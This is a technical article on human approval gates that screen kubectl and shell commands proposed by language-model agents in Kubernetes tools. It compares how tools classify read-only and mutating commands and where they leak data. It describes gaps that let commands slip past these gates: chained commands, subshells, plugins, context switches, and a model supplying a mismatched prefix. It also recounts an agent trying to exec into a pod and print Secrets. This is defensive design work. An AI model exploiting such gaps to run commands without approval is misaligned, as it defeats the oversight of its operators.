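# Human approval gates for shell and kubectl commands proposed by language models in Kubernetes agent tools

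## What an approval gate is and where it sits in a Kubernetes agent

An approval gate is code that handles each command a language model proposes before the command reaches the machine. The gate runs the command, asks a person first, or refuses it. People now use such gates with Kubernetes, among other systems. Kubernetes is open-source software for running applications across many computers. Tools like kubectl-ai, HolmesGPT and kagent let a language model inspect and change a live Kubernetes installation, using much the same operations as a human operator.

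### The cluster, and whose rights a command carries

A Kubernetes installation, called a cluster, has a control plane, which manages the cluster's state, and one or more worker nodes, the machines that run applications. Applications run in pods, each made up of one or more related containers, and a program on every node keeps its pods running. Operators seldom create pods by hand. Instead, they write a Deployment, an object that specifies which containers to run and how many copies, and the control plane creates pods to match. Requests to the cluster go through the API server, the control plane component that accepts them over HTTP.

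Most people send those requests with kubectl, the standard command-line tool, which turns each command into one or more HTTP requests. Kubernetes' *The kubectl command-line tool* points out that reading logs and creating a Deployment take the same path. Read-only commands therefore have no separate, safer channel, and a person or program has to judge whether a command is harmless from what it requests.

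kubectl reads a kubeconfig file to determine where to send a request and which user to send it as. By default, this file is .kube/config in the user's home directory. *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files* explains that the file can hold several contexts, each combining a cluster, a namespace (a named subdivision of a cluster) and a user. A command that doesn't name a context uses the current one, so the same command can delete a pod in a test cluster or in production, depending on a setting that isn't shown in the command.

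The API server first establishes which user a request comes from, then checks whether that user may do what the request asks. In an example that Kubernetes gives, a user called Bob may read pods in one namespace but may not write there or read in another namespace. Most clusters express such permissions in role-based access control (RBAC). An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, executing its outputs and feeding the results back to it. If an agent on Alice's laptop uses her kubeconfig, its requests arrive as hers, and the permission check can't distinguish commands she typed from commands a model wrote. The agent can therefore do anything she is permitted to do, such as delete the production database. An agent in a pod inside the cluster can instead use a service account, an identity meant for programs, which has only the rights an administrator gave it.

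### The agent loop

The model itself executes nothing. It produces text, and the program around it acts on that text, which is why there is a place to put a gate at all. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The person types a request in ordinary language.
2. The program sends the request to the model, along with a list of available tools. The model replies with an answer or with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as a kubectl command line.
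3. The gate examines the tool call before anything runs, and decides whether to run it, ask, or refuse.
4. If the call passes, the program executes it with the credentials it holds.
5. The program adds the output to the conversation, or a note that the command did not run, and sends everything back to the model, which proposes another call or gives its answer.

The loop ends when the model answers without calling another tool, or after a maximum number of rounds, which is 20 by default in Google Cloud's *kubectl-ai*.

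In step 3, according to the blog of kagent, an open-source project for agents that run inside the cluster, the executing code calls a confirmation function and blocks. An event goes to the user interface, which draws the buttons, and the code resumes only when the person responds. The example agent in kagent's tutorial combines this gate with an instruction to the model. Its system message (the standing text that the model receives before any request) includes an instruction to explain its plans before making changes, and a separate list names the tools that must wait for approval. The model may not follow the instruction, but the program enforces the list whatever the model writes. The agent also has a tool for asking the user questions, such as what to call a new namespace. That tool pauses the loop too, but it isn't an approval gate because the model decides when to use it.

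GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which documents a beta feature of the GitLab development platform, names the three outcomes Always Allow, Always Ask and Always Deny. By default, GitLab allows tools that read and requires approval for tools that write or delete. When a person clicks Reject, the model receives a rejection signal and may try another way or stop. When an administrator has set a tool to Always Deny, GitLab hides the tool from the model and doesn't prompt the user. kagent passes the person's reason to the model along with the rejection. Typing a reason seems worth the small effort, since a model that receives only a failure signal could easily propose nearly the same command again.

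### A pod that keeps restarting

Suppose Alice runs an online shop and asks her agent why a pod of the checkout service keeps restarting. The agent's gate lets reading commands through and asks about the rest. Over four turns of the loop the model proposes these commands (the pod's name shortened to "checkout-1"):

| Proposed command | Effect | Gate | What Alice sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| `kubectl get pods -n shop` | Lists the pods and their restart counts | Runs it | The list, with no prompt |
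| `kubectl describe pod checkout-1 -n shop` | Shows the pod's settings and recent events | Runs it | The details, with no prompt |
| `kubectl logs checkout-1 -n shop --previous` | Shows the output of the container that last stopped | Runs it | The log lines, with no prompt |
| `kubectl rollout restart deployment/checkout -n shop` | Replaces every pod of the Deployment | Asks | The command and a request for a yes or no |

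The first three commands are read-only. They don't change the cluster or Alice's machine, though they may disclose data. The fourth is a mutating command, one that creates, changes or deletes something, even though Alice's pod is already restarting and the command leaves the application's settings alone. Guarino explains in *kubectl rollout restart deployment* that the command writes the current time into the Deployment's pod template, which causes the control plane to replace the old pods with new ones, by default a few at a time.

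A real tool would behave much as the table shows. According to Holmes' *Bash Toolset*, HolmesGPT approves `get`, `describe` and `logs` in advance, asks for approval before running commands outside its list, such as a rollout restart, and refuses outright any commands on its operator's denylist, such as those that read the cluster's stored passwords and keys.

Suppose the second command showed that the container had exceeded its memory limit, and the model attributed this to a memory leak and proposed a restart. If Alice approves, Kubernetes replaces all the pods with new ones that have the same limit. If she remembers that a colleague lowered the limit yesterday, she can reject the restart and give this as her reason, which adds information that the three reading commands did not return. The model will probably then propose raising the limit, which also requires her approval because it is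 a mutating command.

### The gate's two errors

A gate of this kind can let a mutating command run without asking (a missed prompt) or ask about a harmless one (a needless prompt). In Alice's case, letting the restart run without asking would be a missed prompt, and asking her to approve get, describe and logs would create three needless prompts before the one for the restart. According to the kagent blog, nobody wants to click Approve every time the agent reads something.

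Reducing the number of changes that run without approval tends to increase the number of unnecessary approval requests, and vice versa. For example, `kubectl rollout` has subcommands including `status`, which reports how a rollout is going, and `restart` and `undo`, which change the Deployment. A gate that sorts commands only by the first word after `kubectl` has to treat all of these alike. If it classifies `rollout` as read-only, restarts run without approval, but if it classifies `rollout` as a change, every status check requires approval. Checking the second word as well avoids both errors here, so the trade-off applies only while the gate's ability to distinguish commands stays the same.

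But the gate can't classify every command from its text. Anyone can extend kubectl with plugins, which are separate programs that add subcommands, and a plugin's name reveals little about what it does. The gate therefore needs a default for commands it can't classify. In a made-up example of 100 proposed commands, the gate classifies 80 as reading and 10 as changing something, but can't classify the other 10, of which 2 change something. If it asks Alice to approve all 10, she gets 8 unnecessary prompts and no changes run without her approval. If it runs all 10 without asking, she gets no unnecessary prompts, but 2 changes run without her approval. Reducing both kinds of error requires a gate that can classify more of the 10, whichever default it uses.

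The tools differ on this default. HolmesGPT asks for approval before running any command that is on neither of its lists. kagent runs every tool that the agent's author has not marked for approval. The kagent blog describes this as an advantage because new read-only tools work without extra configuration, but a new tool that deletes resources also runs without approval if the author forgets to mark it.

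Prompting for approval in every doubtful case can make a gate less effective. A needless prompt takes only a few seconds to answer, while a missing one may lead to the loss of a database. But someone who has approved thirty harmless commands in a row may approve the thirty-first without reading it, in which case the prompt provides no protection.

### Confirmation before language models

Kubernetes users wanted confirmation prompts well before any model wrote their commands. Zaneski (2021), in *[RFC] Protecting users of kubectl delete*, wrote to fellow Kubernetes developers that stories of accidental deletion seemed to be on the rise. kubectl deletes a namespace and everything in it without prompting for confirmation, and a hasty tab completion can select the wrong one. He proposed a year of warnings, after which kubectl would require confirmation for deletions that use the "all" flags. Several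 maintainers objected because a new prompt would break the many scripts that run kubectl with nobody there to answer. One of them, Tim Hockin, still admitted to having "absolutely flubbed" the choice of cluster or namespace many times. Daniel Smith suggested prompting only when a terminal is present, but Benjamin Elder replied that some automated build systems present a terminal too.

Kubernetes' *KEP-3895* (2023), a formal enhancement proposal, added an interactive flag to kubectl delete. With the flag on, kubectl lists everything it is about to delete, goes ahead only if the user types y, and deletes only objects that were on the list. One motivating case is a user who means to delete every "pvc" (a claim on storage) in one namespace but types "pv" and deletes the storage volumes of the entire cluster. KEP-3895 also considers asking about each object in turn, which it notes might be tedious,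 and offering a "yes to all" answer, which it notes amounts to approving deletions the user has not seen. The flag became stable in Kubernetes 1.30 and is still listed in Kubernetes' *kubectl delete*, the reference page for version 1.37. It has always been off by default to avoid breaking existing scripts.

*Kubectl Confirm Plugin* (brianpursley, 2022) adds a confirmation step before any kubectl command. It prints the context, cluster, user and namespace. Where the command allows it, the plugin also shows the result of a dry run, in which the API server checks a change without storing it, and a line-by-line comparison of the object before and after. It then waits for the user to type the exact word "yes".

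Neither safeguard works unchanged in an agent, because both depend on whoever writes the command choosing to use them, and here that is the model. The check therefore has to sit outside kubectl, in the program that runs the loop. Breaking old scripts is mostly not a concern there, and kubectl-ai asks by default before running commands that modify resources, though the user can turn this off.

The larger difference is in what the person at the prompt knows. Someone who typed "pv" for "pvc" knows which command they meant and can spot the slip by checking the preview. Alice only wanted to know why a pod kept restarting, and the prompt shows her a command that the model wrote, based on the model's own diagnosis. She has to work out what the command does and then whether the diagnosis supports it. The difference is not absolute, since KEP-3895 also cites a user who deleted all namespaces without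 understanding what that would do, and people have always pasted commands they did not fully follow. A good preview helps in those cases and would help Alice too, by showing her which pods the restart replaces, but it would not show her whether replacing them is the right thing to do.

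## Which kubectl and shell commands only read, and which change something

A command has to be classified as reading or changing something before the gate runs it or asks for approval. A fixed list, a model or a person can do this, but all three need the same classes and run into the same cases that are hard to classify.

### From API verbs to kubectl subcommands

The starting point for telling whether a Kubernetes API request reads or changes something is its verb. The API server derives the verb mostly from the request's HTTP method and checks the user's permissions against it. According to Kubernetes' *Authorization*, a GET request counts as get for a single object, list for a collection, and watch for a stream of updates. POST counts as create, PUT as update, PATCH as patch, and DELETE as delete, or as deletecollection for a whole collection. According to Kubernetes, a PUT can also count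 as a create if the object doesn't already exist, but it changes the cluster either way.

Requests with the verbs get, list and watch usually only read, and requests with other verbs usually change something, but there are exceptions both ways. `kubectl auth can-i` checks with the API server whether a user may do something by creating a review object whose status field holds the answer. Its verb is create, but it leaves the cluster as it was. Conversely, Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that get permission on the proxy to a node's own API "is not a read-only permission", because it lets the holder run commands in every pod on that node. Those requests also bypass the audit log and admission control, the checks that the API server applies to a change before storing it. A gate that relied on the verb alone would require approval for `kubectl auth can-i` but not for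 commands run through the node proxy.

A gate for command lines receives kubectl subcommands, which don't match API verbs one to one. `describe` may send several read requests to build one summary. `apply` creates an object if it is missing and patches it if it exists. `drain` closes a node to new pods and then evicts the pods already there. The table sorts the common subcommands. A command that alters Alice's own files counts as a change even if the cluster stays the same.

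| Command | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `get` | Reads | Sends get, list or watch requests |
| `describe` | Reads | Combines several reading requests |
| `logs` | Reads | Prints what a container has written |
| `top` | Reads | Shows processor and memory use |
| `explain`, `api-resources` | Reads | Print documentation and the available resource types |
| `wait` | Reads | Blocks until a condition holds |
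| `rollout status`, `rollout history` | Reads | Report on a rollout and its earlier revisions |
| `rollout restart`, `undo`, `pause`, `resume` | Changes | Replace pods, restore an old revision, or hold and release a rollout |
| `config view`, `config get-contexts` | Reads | Print settings from the kubeconfig file |
| `config use-context` | Changes | Rewrites the kubeconfig file, so later commands may go to another cluster |
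| `auth can-i`, `auth whoami` | Reads | Ask about permissions and identity |
| `auth reconcile` | Changes | Creates and updates roles and role bindings |
| `create`, `run`, `expose` | Changes | Add objects; `run` starts a new pod |
| `apply`, `replace` | Changes | Create or overwrite objects from a file |
| `patch`, `edit`, `set` | Changes | Alter fields of an existing object |
| `label`, `annotate` | Changes | Alter metadata that policies and other programs may rely on |
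| `scale`, `autoscale` | Changes | Set the number of copies, or a rule for it |
| `delete` | Changes | Removes objects |
| `cordon`, `drain`, `taint` | Changes | Restrict which pods a node accepts; `drain` also evicts |
| `certificate approve` | Changes | Approves a request for a certificate that proves an identity |
| `cp` | Changes | Writes files in a container or on the local machine |
| `debug` | Changes | Adds a container to a pod or creates a new pod |
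| `exec` | Depends on the command inside it | Runs a program in a container |
| `port-forward`, `proxy` | Depends on the traffic | Open a path from the local machine into the cluster |

### Subcommands that split

Whether a `config` or `auth` command only reads or changes something depends on the subcommand, as it does for `rollout`. kubectl's one-line summaries are a poor guide to this. Kubernetes' *kubectl reference* summarises `auth` as "Inspect authorization", but one of its three subcommands, `reconcile`, creates missing roles and bindings from a file and adds permissions to existing ones, according to Kubernetes' *kubectl auth reconcile*. The summary for `config` is "Modify kubeconfig files", although five of its fifteen subcommands only print something. An approval list based on these summaries would let an agent change permissions without asking and would require approval each time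 it viewed the current context.

Of the `kubectl config` commands that change the kubeconfig file, agents are most likely to use `use-context`. Its risk is easy to underrate because it doesn't change any object in a cluster. Suppose Alice is working in her test cluster, and the agent switches the context to production, without an approval prompt, to compare settings. Two commands later, it proposes a rollout restart. Unless the approval prompt shows the context, it looks the same as it would have before the switch, and Alice approves the restart thinking it will run in the test cluster. The switch also changes the context in her other terminal windows if they use the same kubeconfig file.

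A single flag or subcommand can make a kubectl command read-only. `annotate` changes an object, but `annotate --list` only displays its annotations. The `view-last-applied` subcommand of `apply` also only reads.

### Commands that carry other commands

`kubectl exec checkout-1 -- date` prints the time inside a container, but the same subcommand can also run a program that deletes files. Its interactive form opens a shell in the container, and the original command line doesn't show what will be typed there, so a gate can't classify those commands in advance. A gate can treat every `exec` as a change, which is simple but causes some unnecessary prompts, or it can classify the inner command as it would any other shell command.

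`port-forward` and `proxy` are harder to classify because their effects depend on the traffic later sent through them. `port-forward` opens a tunnel to a pod, which might be running a database. Kubernetes' *kubectl proxy* explains that `proxy` forwards everything arriving at a local port to the API server, except for one path reserved for static files. Approving `proxy` is therefore close to approving whatever requests follow it. Those requests aren't kubectl commands, so a gate that only classifies kubectl won't recognise them.

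`cp` and `debug` always change something. Kubernetes' *kubectl cp* describes copying to and from containers, so the direction determines whether the new file ends up in the cluster or on the local machine. The changes `debug` makes vary in size. Kubernetes' *kubectl debug* lists three actions, depending on the target: copying a pod with altered settings, adding a temporary container to a running pod, or creating a pod on a node with access to the node's files. Another flag, used with the copy, deletes the original pod. Troubleshooting guides recommend `debug` for diagnosis, and a model investigating a fault may well propose it for that purpose, but a gate shouldn't treat it as read-only like `describe` and `logs`.

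### What a reading command gives away

In *I Built a Read-Only kubectl So AI Agents Can't Break My Cluster*, the developer Mustafa Veysi Soyvural recalls giving Anthropic's model Claude access to a staging cluster. Within minutes, he writes, Claude had tried to run a command in a pod with `exec` and to print in full a Secret, the Kubernetes object that stores passwords, keys and tokens. The `exec` command might have changed something, while printing the Secret would only have read data. A read-only command can still do harm, though, because it can expose those credentials.

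Allowing an agent to list Secrets but not get them does not protect their values, because the get, list and watch permissions all give access to the same data. By default, kubectl prints a table of names, types and ages, but the same permission lets the agent choose another output format, for which the API server returns the full objects. The values in them are encoded in base64, which anyone can decode without a key.

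Credentials are also stored outside Secrets. The kubeconfig file can hold passwords, certificates and keys for every cluster Alice uses, and `config view` can print these credentials, though it is on many lists of safe commands. Kubernetes' *kubectl config view* includes an example that shows raw certificate data and exposed secrets, and another that extracts a user's password.

Logs, which agents read constantly when diagnosing faults, can also expose sensitive data. Tyk's *Read-only agents are still a data leak* lists what applications accidentally log, including tokens, email addresses, request payloads and customer identifiers. Tyk sells software for controlling access to APIs, so it has a commercial interest in this concern, but it cites concrete cases, such as a flaw in a Kubernetes storage driver that wrote service account tokens to its logs. In Alice's shop, `kubectl logs checkout-1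 --previous` ran without an approval prompt. If the checkout service logs each failed order, the output may include customers' names and addresses.

When an agent runs a command, the output goes beyond the terminal and becomes part of the model's context, the text the model receives with each request. If an outside company hosts the model, the program has now sent the customers' addresses outside Alice's company, and it may send them again on every later round. Alice can't take the addresses back or replace them as she could a leaked password.

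A command that only reads can also expose a credential that lets someone make changes. For example, anyone who obtains a database password can log in to the database directly, with rights that Kubernetes never checks. Conversely, a user who can create pods in a namespace can access its Secrets by mounting them in a new pod, even without permission to read Secrets directly.

A gate therefore needs separate checks for what a command would disclose and what it would change. Evaneos' *kubectl-readonly*, a wrapper that runs only the read commands on its list, lets an agent see which Secrets exist but blocks the output formats that print their values. Soyvural's *kubectl-ro* also blocks such requests. When it runs as a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to agents, it replaces the values with a placeholder. Both protections cover only Secret objects, so a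 password that an application writes to its log would still reach the model.

### Reversibility and the number of objects

Knowing that a command changes something doesn't tell Alice how bad a mistake would be. Here are four commands that any gate should class as mutating:

| Command | What it affects | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl scale deployment/checkout --replicas=0 -n shop` | Every pod of one Deployment | Set the old number again; nobody can check out in the meantime |
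| `kubectl delete pod checkout-1 -n shop` | One pod | The control plane creates a replacement; data held only inside the old pod is gone |
| `kubectl delete pvc orders-db -n shop` | One claim on storage, and possibly the stored data | Restore a backup, unless the storage itself survives |
| `kubectl delete namespace shop` | Every object in the namespace | Recreate each object from saved files and restore the data from backups |

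Ranking the four commands by verb puts them in the wrong order of severity. Three are deletions, but deleting a pod that a Deployment manages is the mildest of the four, and operators do it routinely to get a fresh copy. Scaling sounds like routine tuning and leaves the Deployment in place, but scaling to zero replicas takes the checkout offline.

Even a reader who knows Kubernetes well can't tell from the command alone whether deleting a persistent volume claim (the "pvc" in the command) will destroy Alice's orders. That depends on the reclaim policy of the volume behind the claim. If the policy is Delete, the usual one for volumes that the cluster creates on demand, the storage is deleted along with the claim. If it is Retain, the data stays and an administrator can recover it by hand.

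The number of objects a command affects is just as hard to tell from its text. `kubectl delete pods -l app=checkout` removes every pod with that label, which could be two pods or two hundred, and finding out requires querying the cluster. The API has a separate verb for deleting a collection, but deleting a namespace, the largest case in the table, uses the plain delete verb because a namespace is a single object.

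Most published classifications don't go this far. HOL Guard's *Kubernetes operation protection* is the catalogue of a program that intercepts coding agents' commands. It has 33 entries, 29 for kubectl and 4 for Helm, a package manager for Kubernetes. By default, Guard holds 32 of them for review and allows one, which covers `get` and `describe`. The catalogue rates the severity of 4 entries as critical, 28 as high and 1 as low. Adding a note to a Deployment with `annotate` is rated the same as `delete`, which has a single entry whether it removes a pod or a namespace. A forced `replace`, which deletes an object and creates it again, is critical, while deleting the object permanently is only high. The grades may reflect how a command works more than what Alice could lose.

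Adding more categories doesn't solve the problem by itself. *KubeIntellect*, an agent framework for managing clusters, sorts Kubernetes operations into seven categories, including read, write, delete, execute, and scale or lifecycle (Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, 2025). But its delete category gives as examples both deleting one job and deleting all the pods in a namespace, and logs appear under both read and execute.

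Some small changes affect much more than the object they modify. Security policies in a cluster often apply to namespaces by label, so the Kubernetes documentation warns that a user who can relabel a namespace may end up with looser rules than the administrator intended. A second short command can restore the label, but it doesn't undo the effects of anything that ran in the namespace in the meantime.

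A gate that records a command's object type and scope, as well as its class, can at least treat the last two rows of the table differently from the second row. For a PersistentVolumeClaim, the gate would also have to look up the volume's reclaim policy in the cluster before showing the approval prompt.

### Shell commands

Many agents can run any shell command, not only kubectl. A shell is the program that reads a command line and starts the programs it names. It can combine several programs in one line, so whether the line only reads or also changes something depends on every part. For example, `kubectl get pods -n shop > pods.txt` reads the cluster, but the `>` redirect overwrites a local file. A pipe, written `|`, feeds one program's output to the next. Piping `kubectl get` into a program that only filters text is still a read, but piping it into one that deletes whatever is named in its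 input is a deletion.

A single program can also either read or change files, depending on how it is called. `sed` prints edited text, but with the flag `-i` it rewrites the file. `find` searches for files and can delete the ones it finds. Other programs run a second command. `timeout` stops it after a set time, `bash -c` runs a line of shell text, and `xargs` builds commands from its input. These programs take the class of whatever they run. With `xargs`, part of that command doesn't exist until the previous program has produced its output. Variables cause the same problem because a loop over several namespaces contains a variable where the namespace should be.

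A strict definition counts far too many shell commands as changing something. `git fetch` alters the machine because it downloads a software project's latest history, but hardly anyone would want a prompt for it. Evaneos' *agent-callable* (2026), a filter for the shell commands of coding agents, divides side effects into three kinds. It blocks effects on remote services, such as those of `kubectl apply`, and lasting changes to a tool's configuration, but allows local downloads and similar files that help an investigation. Redirects may write only to directories the user has listed or to the null device, which discards what it receives. This seems a sensible exception to the strict definition for an agent that works on a laptop, because it is easy to delete the files it creates there but not to undo its changes in production.

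A command that runs a script can't be classified by its text, because the text doesn't show what the script does. `check-health.sh` may only check a service's health, or it may also restart the service when the check fails. Evaneos lets an agent run a JavaScript project's scripts if they have names like `test`, `lint` or `build`. Most of those are harmless, but the project's developers decide what `test` does, and in some projects it empties a database first. A script can also change between runs, and the model may have written it a minute ago.

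kubectl has the same gap in two places. `kubectl apply -f fix.yaml` does whatever the file specifies. And a plugin needs only a name that starts with `kubectl-` and a place on the search path, Kubernetes explains, so installing a program can add a subcommand that no list covers. A gate could read the script or the file before deciding, which helps with short ones, but a script can call other scripts or download more code. Unless the gate has some other reason to trust the contents, the safe class is "changes".

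### Where published lists disagree

Evaneos, Soyvural, HOL Guard and HolmesGPT all let an agent get and describe ordinary objects freely, and either require a person's approval for `exec`, `apply` and `delete` or block them. Their disagreements come mostly from different ideas of whether "safe" should cover only the cluster or also Alice's machine and her data.

The clearest conflict is over `config use-context`. Evaneos allows it, HOL Guard holds it for review and rates it high, and HolmesGPT's built-in lists include only the `config` subcommands that print. Allowing it is defensible if the only concern is whether the command changes the cluster. But Evaneos's own agent-callable blocks lasting changes to a tool's configuration, including the equivalent setting for Google's cloud tool, and switching the context looks like the same kind of change. Asking for approval is the better choice because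 the switch affects every later prompt.

Evaneos and Soyvural disagree about whether `kubectl describe secret` reveals secret values. Evaneos allows the command, saying it shows only the size of each value. Soyvural blocks it, saying it prints the same passwords in a different format. Evaneos is right about ordinary Secrets. But the output differs between types of Secret, so anyone writing a list should try the command on a dummy Secret of each type in use before copying either rule. Until then, blocking it does little harm, since `get secrets` already shows which Secrets exist.

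Evaneos and HOL Guard also differ on commands that keep running. Evaneos allows following a log or watching pods indefinitely, on the grounds that both only read. HOL Guard's one permissive entry excludes streaming reads, as well as reads that impersonate another user, go to a different server or load another kubeconfig file. None of these changes an object, but the last three change whose rights the command uses or which cluster it reaches, so an ordinary-looking `get` may return data that Alice never meant the agent to have. HOL Guard's catalogue has no entry for `logs` or `rollout status`, so their handling depends on the surrounding policy.

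Evaneos also counts `kustomize` as safe. This subcommand assembles configuration files and prints the result. Evaneos blocks four of its flags because they let the command run other programs, use the network or read files outside the project folder. `kustomize` would pass any test based on whether the subcommand writes to the cluster. Someone had to know the flags to see that it could also start an arbitrary program on Alice's laptop.

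## Filters that classify a command by fixed rules

A static filter classifies commands by fixed rules, without a language model. It takes the text of a proposed command and returns one of the gate's three outcomes: run, ask or refuse. It answers almost immediately and always gives the same answer for the same text, and anyone can look up the rule behind an answer. However, it can use only the command's text and what its developers wrote in advance.

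### From a line of text to a decision

A careful filter works roughly like this, though real tools leave out some of the steps:

```
classify(line):
    tree = parse(line)                      # apply the shell's grammar
    if the parser can't read the whole line:
        return ASK
    result = RUN
    for each segment in tree:               # one program and its arguments
        program, subcommand, flags = identify(segment)
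        verdict = lookup(program, subcommand, flags)
        if the lookup finds no entry:
            verdict = ASK
        if the segment writes to a file:
            verdict = strictest(verdict, ASK)
        result = strictest(result, verdict)
    return result

# strictest: REFUSE outranks ASK, and ASK outranks RUN
```

A segment is one program with its arguments. Pipes, `&&` and semicolons separate segments only where the shell treats them as separators, so a filter parses the line before splitting it. In `grep "error|warning"`, the bar is part of the search pattern, and a filter that split the line at every bar would treat `warning"` as a program name.

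In these five lines, the allowlist contains the reading commands from Alice's case, `rollout status` and a few text tools. The denylist contains `sudo`, which runs a program with administrator rights.

```
1.  kubectl get pods | grep error | head -10
    kubectl get: run     grep: run     head: run          ->  RUN

2.  kubectl -n shop rollout status deployment/checkout
    kubectl rollout status: run                           ->  RUN

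3.  kubectl get pods && kubectl rollout restart deployment/checkout
    kubectl get: run     kubectl rollout restart: ask     ->  ASK

4.  sudo kubectl get pods
    sudo: refuse                                          ->  REFUSE

5.  ./check-health.sh checkout
    no entry: ask                                         ->  ASK
```

For line 2, the filter must be programmed to treat `shop` as the value of `-n`. Otherwise, it will read `shop` as the subcommand, find no entry for it and ask for approval. The restart in line 3 means the whole line needs approval, because the shell receives the line as a unit and Alice's approval would cover both halves.

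Taking the strictest result also blocks harmless commands that are chained to a guarded one. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) measured this over seven weeks of research work with a coding agent in June and July 2026. Rules that match text in the command refused 64 calls, and in 54 of them the model had chained several commands, only one of which contained a guarded word. The model can send the harmless commands again, but that takes another round. A gate that names the offending segment in its reply would probably save some of those rounds, and it would take almost no work to build.

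Other tools treat chained commands differently. AgentScope, a framework for building agents, counts a chain as read-only if every part is read-only, and counts any line that redirects output to a file as a change, according to its *Tool-Level Checks* documentation. Docker's *Shell Tool* never matches a chained line against its list of safe commands, so Docker's agent would still ask about line 1 in the mode that runs safe commands automatically. This avoids mistakes in splitting a line, but the user gets a prompt for every pipeline, and models write many pipelines. Evaneos remarks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rarely runs simple commands.

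### How the Kubernetes tools do it

HolmesGPT matches commands by prefix. According to Holmes, a segment passes if it begins with an entry on the list, so `kubectl get` covers `kubectl get pods -n production` but not `kubectl delete pod my-pod`. Each segment of a pipeline must match an entry. The built-in "core" list, the default on a personal machine, contains thirteen kubectl entries, the JSON tool `jq`, text tools such as `grep` and `head`, and a few commands that report on the system. The "extended" list adds programs that read files, list directories and look inside archives. It is the default when HolmesGPT runs in a container, where there is little on the disk to read. On a personal laptop, `cat` could print the user's private keys, so it needs the user's approval there. Both lists are based on what a command may disclose as well as what it may change. An operator can also start from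 an empty list, and can add entries to whichever list is in use.

No setting in HolmesGPT can permit `sudo`, `su`, or subshells, its term for constructs that make the shell run an inner command and use the output in an outer one. The shell tool of another agent, Zeph (2026), also blocks subshells, on the grounds that nested evaluation can't be safely analysed without running it. Blocking them loses little, because the model can run the inner command separately and write the result into its next command, where the filter can check it and Alice can read it.

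HolmesGPT also requires the model to send a suggested prefix for each segment along with the command. This design is sound only if the code checks that each segment begins with its suggested prefix. Otherwise the model could get a segment approved by suggesting a prefix that doesn't match it.

HolmesGPT did not always filter commands by prefix. Its documentation from January 2026 describes a toolset that was off by default and checked a command's options as well as its name. The toolset covered `sed` and `awk`, two text-processing tools that neither of the later lists includes. Prefixes are probably attractive because an operator can add a program in one line, whereas checking options requires knowing what each option does, but a prefix rule doesn't restrict what follows the prefix.

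k13d's *Tool Calling* documents another Kubernetes assistant, which parses each command into a syntax tree, a representation of the line's grammatical structure. In the documentation's own example, a line begins with `kubectl get pods` and pipes the result into a program that deletes files. The tree exposes the deletion, which a check of the line's first words would miss. k13d then sorts commands into five classes: read-only, write, dangerous, unknown and hard-blocked. Separating dangerous commands such as `delete` and `drain` from ordinary writes lets an operator refuse deletions altogether while still approving a change of scale.

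Nobody can approve a hard-blocked command in k13d. These commands include `port-forward`, `attach`, `edit` and interactive `exec`, which open a session or connection whose later contents don't appear in the command. k13d also turns its general shell tool off by default. If the operator turns it on, every shell command needs approval, and k13d refuses any shell line that contains kubectl or Helm, so cluster commands stay subject to the kubectl rules. By default, k13d asks for approval even when it classifies a command as read-only, though the operator can change this setting.

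Soyvural's kubectl-ro and Evaneos's kubectl-readonly are both wrappers around kubectl. The shell splits the line and fills in the variables before it starts the wrapper, so in a loop over several namespaces, the wrapper checks the actual name of each one. But the wrapper receives only its own arguments, so something else has to check the rest of the line.

An agent can still call the real kubectl if it is installed alongside a wrapper. Evaneos recommends putting only kubectl-readonly on Claude Code's allowlist and telling the model to prefer it. If the model calls kubectl instead, the user gets the usual approval prompt, so the worst result is an unnecessary interruption. Soyvural compiled kubectl-ro's rules into the program and provided no configuration file, so that nobody can misconfigure it. As a result, users can't add a harmless plugin without changing the source code. kubectl-ro also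 rejects arguments that contain control characters, which models sometimes produce by mistake.

agent-callable grew out of kubectl-readonly and covers more than a dozen other command-line tools with hand-written rules. It usually runs as a hook, a program that Claude Code calls before each shell command. If agent-callable accepts the command, it runs without a prompt. If not, the hook steps aside and Claude Code shows the prompt it would have shown anyway. The hook never blocks anything, so a bug that made it reject every command would only bring back the prompts Alice had before she installed it.

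Unlike Evaneos's wrapper, its hook gets the whole line and parses the full syntax tree, including loops and conditions. But it does so before the shell has filled in the variables, whose values the wrapper does get. Evaneos therefore describes this mode as deliberately weaker at checking arguments, and agent-callable leaves a line to the normal prompt if the program name is itself a variable.

KubeIntellect avoids the shell. KubeIntellect's *Security Model* sets out the checks its `run_kubectl` tool makes on the text:

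1. It rejects any command containing one of seven characters that have a special meaning in the shell, among them `;`, `&`, `$` and `>`.
2. It splits the rest into a list of arguments and starts kubectl directly, so no shell reads the text a second time.
3. It accepts a pipe only if `grep` follows, and does the searching in its own Python code.
4. It confirms that any configuration file sent with the command is well-formed YAML, the format Kubernetes uses.

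KubeIntellect next checks what the command is for. It rejects requests for Secrets, service accounts or listed infrastructure namespaces, then checks whether the user's role allows the operation. It pauses for approval only after these checks, so an operator, who may scale a Deployment but not delete one, is never asked to approve a deletion that the tool would then refuse. The ban on seven special characters blocks some harmless commands because it includes the backslash, which kubectl's output templates often use to start a new line.

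Datadog takes the same idea further on ordinary servers. Its restricted shell contains its own version of every command it offers. None of these commands can write to the file system, and the shell starts no outside programs. In HolmesGPT and agent-callable, the filter parses a line and then a real shell parses it again, so the filter's decision is reliable only if both parse the line the same way. Datadog's shell parses each line only once, but Datadog has to reimplement every command.

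The pipeline in line 1 changes nothing, and yet the tools treat it differently under their default settings:

| Tool | Outcome for line 1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HolmesGPT | Runs | The core list has an entry for each segment |
| k13d | Asks | The default is to ask about reading commands too |
| kubectl-ro | Runs `get pods` | `grep` and `head` never reach the wrapper |
| agent-callable | Runs | Every segment is on its lists |
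| KubeIntellect | Refuses | `head` may not follow a pipe |

### An allowlist that asks and a denylist that runs

All of these filters have gaps, because no list covers every program on a machine. An allowlist filter asks for approval when a command is not on its list, while a denylist filter runs the command without asking, as kagent does with unmarked tools.

Gaps in a denylist also tend to last longer than gaps in an allowlist. Alice notices a missing allowlist entry each time she answers a needless prompt, and she eventually adds it. A missing denylist entry produces no visible sign until a command does damage, and even then someone has to trace the damage back to the list.

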